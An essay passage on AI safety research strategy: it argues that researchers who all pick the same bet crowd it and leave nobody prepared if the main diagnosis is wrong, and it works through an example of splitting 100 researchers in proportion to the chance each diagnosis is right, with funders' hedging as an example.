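The risk is greater when people have to train first, because they can't see how many others are doing the same. The researcher who spent a year learning theory expected to add 18 units a year, since there was only a 10% chance that somebody else would do the work. If enough others trained that year to raise the chance to 70%, the researcher would add only 6 units, less than the 8.4 they gave up. Farmers make the same mistake when they all plant whichever crop was expensive last season and the price falls at harvest.

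AI research may also change faster than people can train for it. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) urged staff at AI companies to check whether their current project was still their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or prevent it from causing a disaster, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Checking often is good advice, but if everyone at several companies moves to the same project at once, they will crowd it.

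A shared diagnosis also leaves nobody prepared if it is wrong. OpenAI, which relies heavily on experiments with its own models, makes this argument for supporting outside researchers. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that if the dominant methods don't scale as expected, "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" elsewhere will be especially important.

Some researchers deliberately choose such work. In *Returning to ARC*, a researcher explains that they passed up many other opportunities in order to look for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, partly because the safety community seems to undervalue this work. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks work to delay or stop the race to build it above most technical safety research.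 The team is continuing anyway because the knowledge may be needed if there is more time.

### How widely to spread the effort

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the main diagnosis is right, and 100 researchers to divide between work that helps only if it is right and work that helps only if it is wrong. If A people do the first kind and B do the second, and returns are logarithmic, the field should maximise

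0.7 ln A + 0.3 ln B

The best split is 70 and 30, the same as the probabilities. If each researcher chose the more likely case, all 100 would do the first kind of work. More than 30 should do the second kind if success would matter more when the diagnosis is wrong. If it would be worth three times as much, the weights become 0.7 and 0.9 (0.3 × 3), and 56 of the 100 should do the second kind.

If the diagnosis turns out to be right, this insurance will have left 70 people instead of 100 on the work that mattered, and the field will have lost about half of what doubling the number of researchers would have added. The loss is greater if teams have a minimum useful size. If an approach needs ten people to make progress, 30 people spread evenly over six approaches will achieve nothing, so the field should fully support only three.

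Funders can diversify more easily than researchers can. Coefficient Giving has one team working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Resolution tries to do something similar by giving several research directors control over their own topics and hiring. But the directors all depend on the same funder and would lose something if automated research disappoints, so their projects aren't fully separate bets.

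Researchers deciding for themselves can at least find out who else plans to switch. Of the 60 who wanted to switch in the example, the 20 with the best personal fit should go. Nobody can make the other 40 stay, but if people announced their plans before they started training, many of the 40 would see that the topic was filling up.
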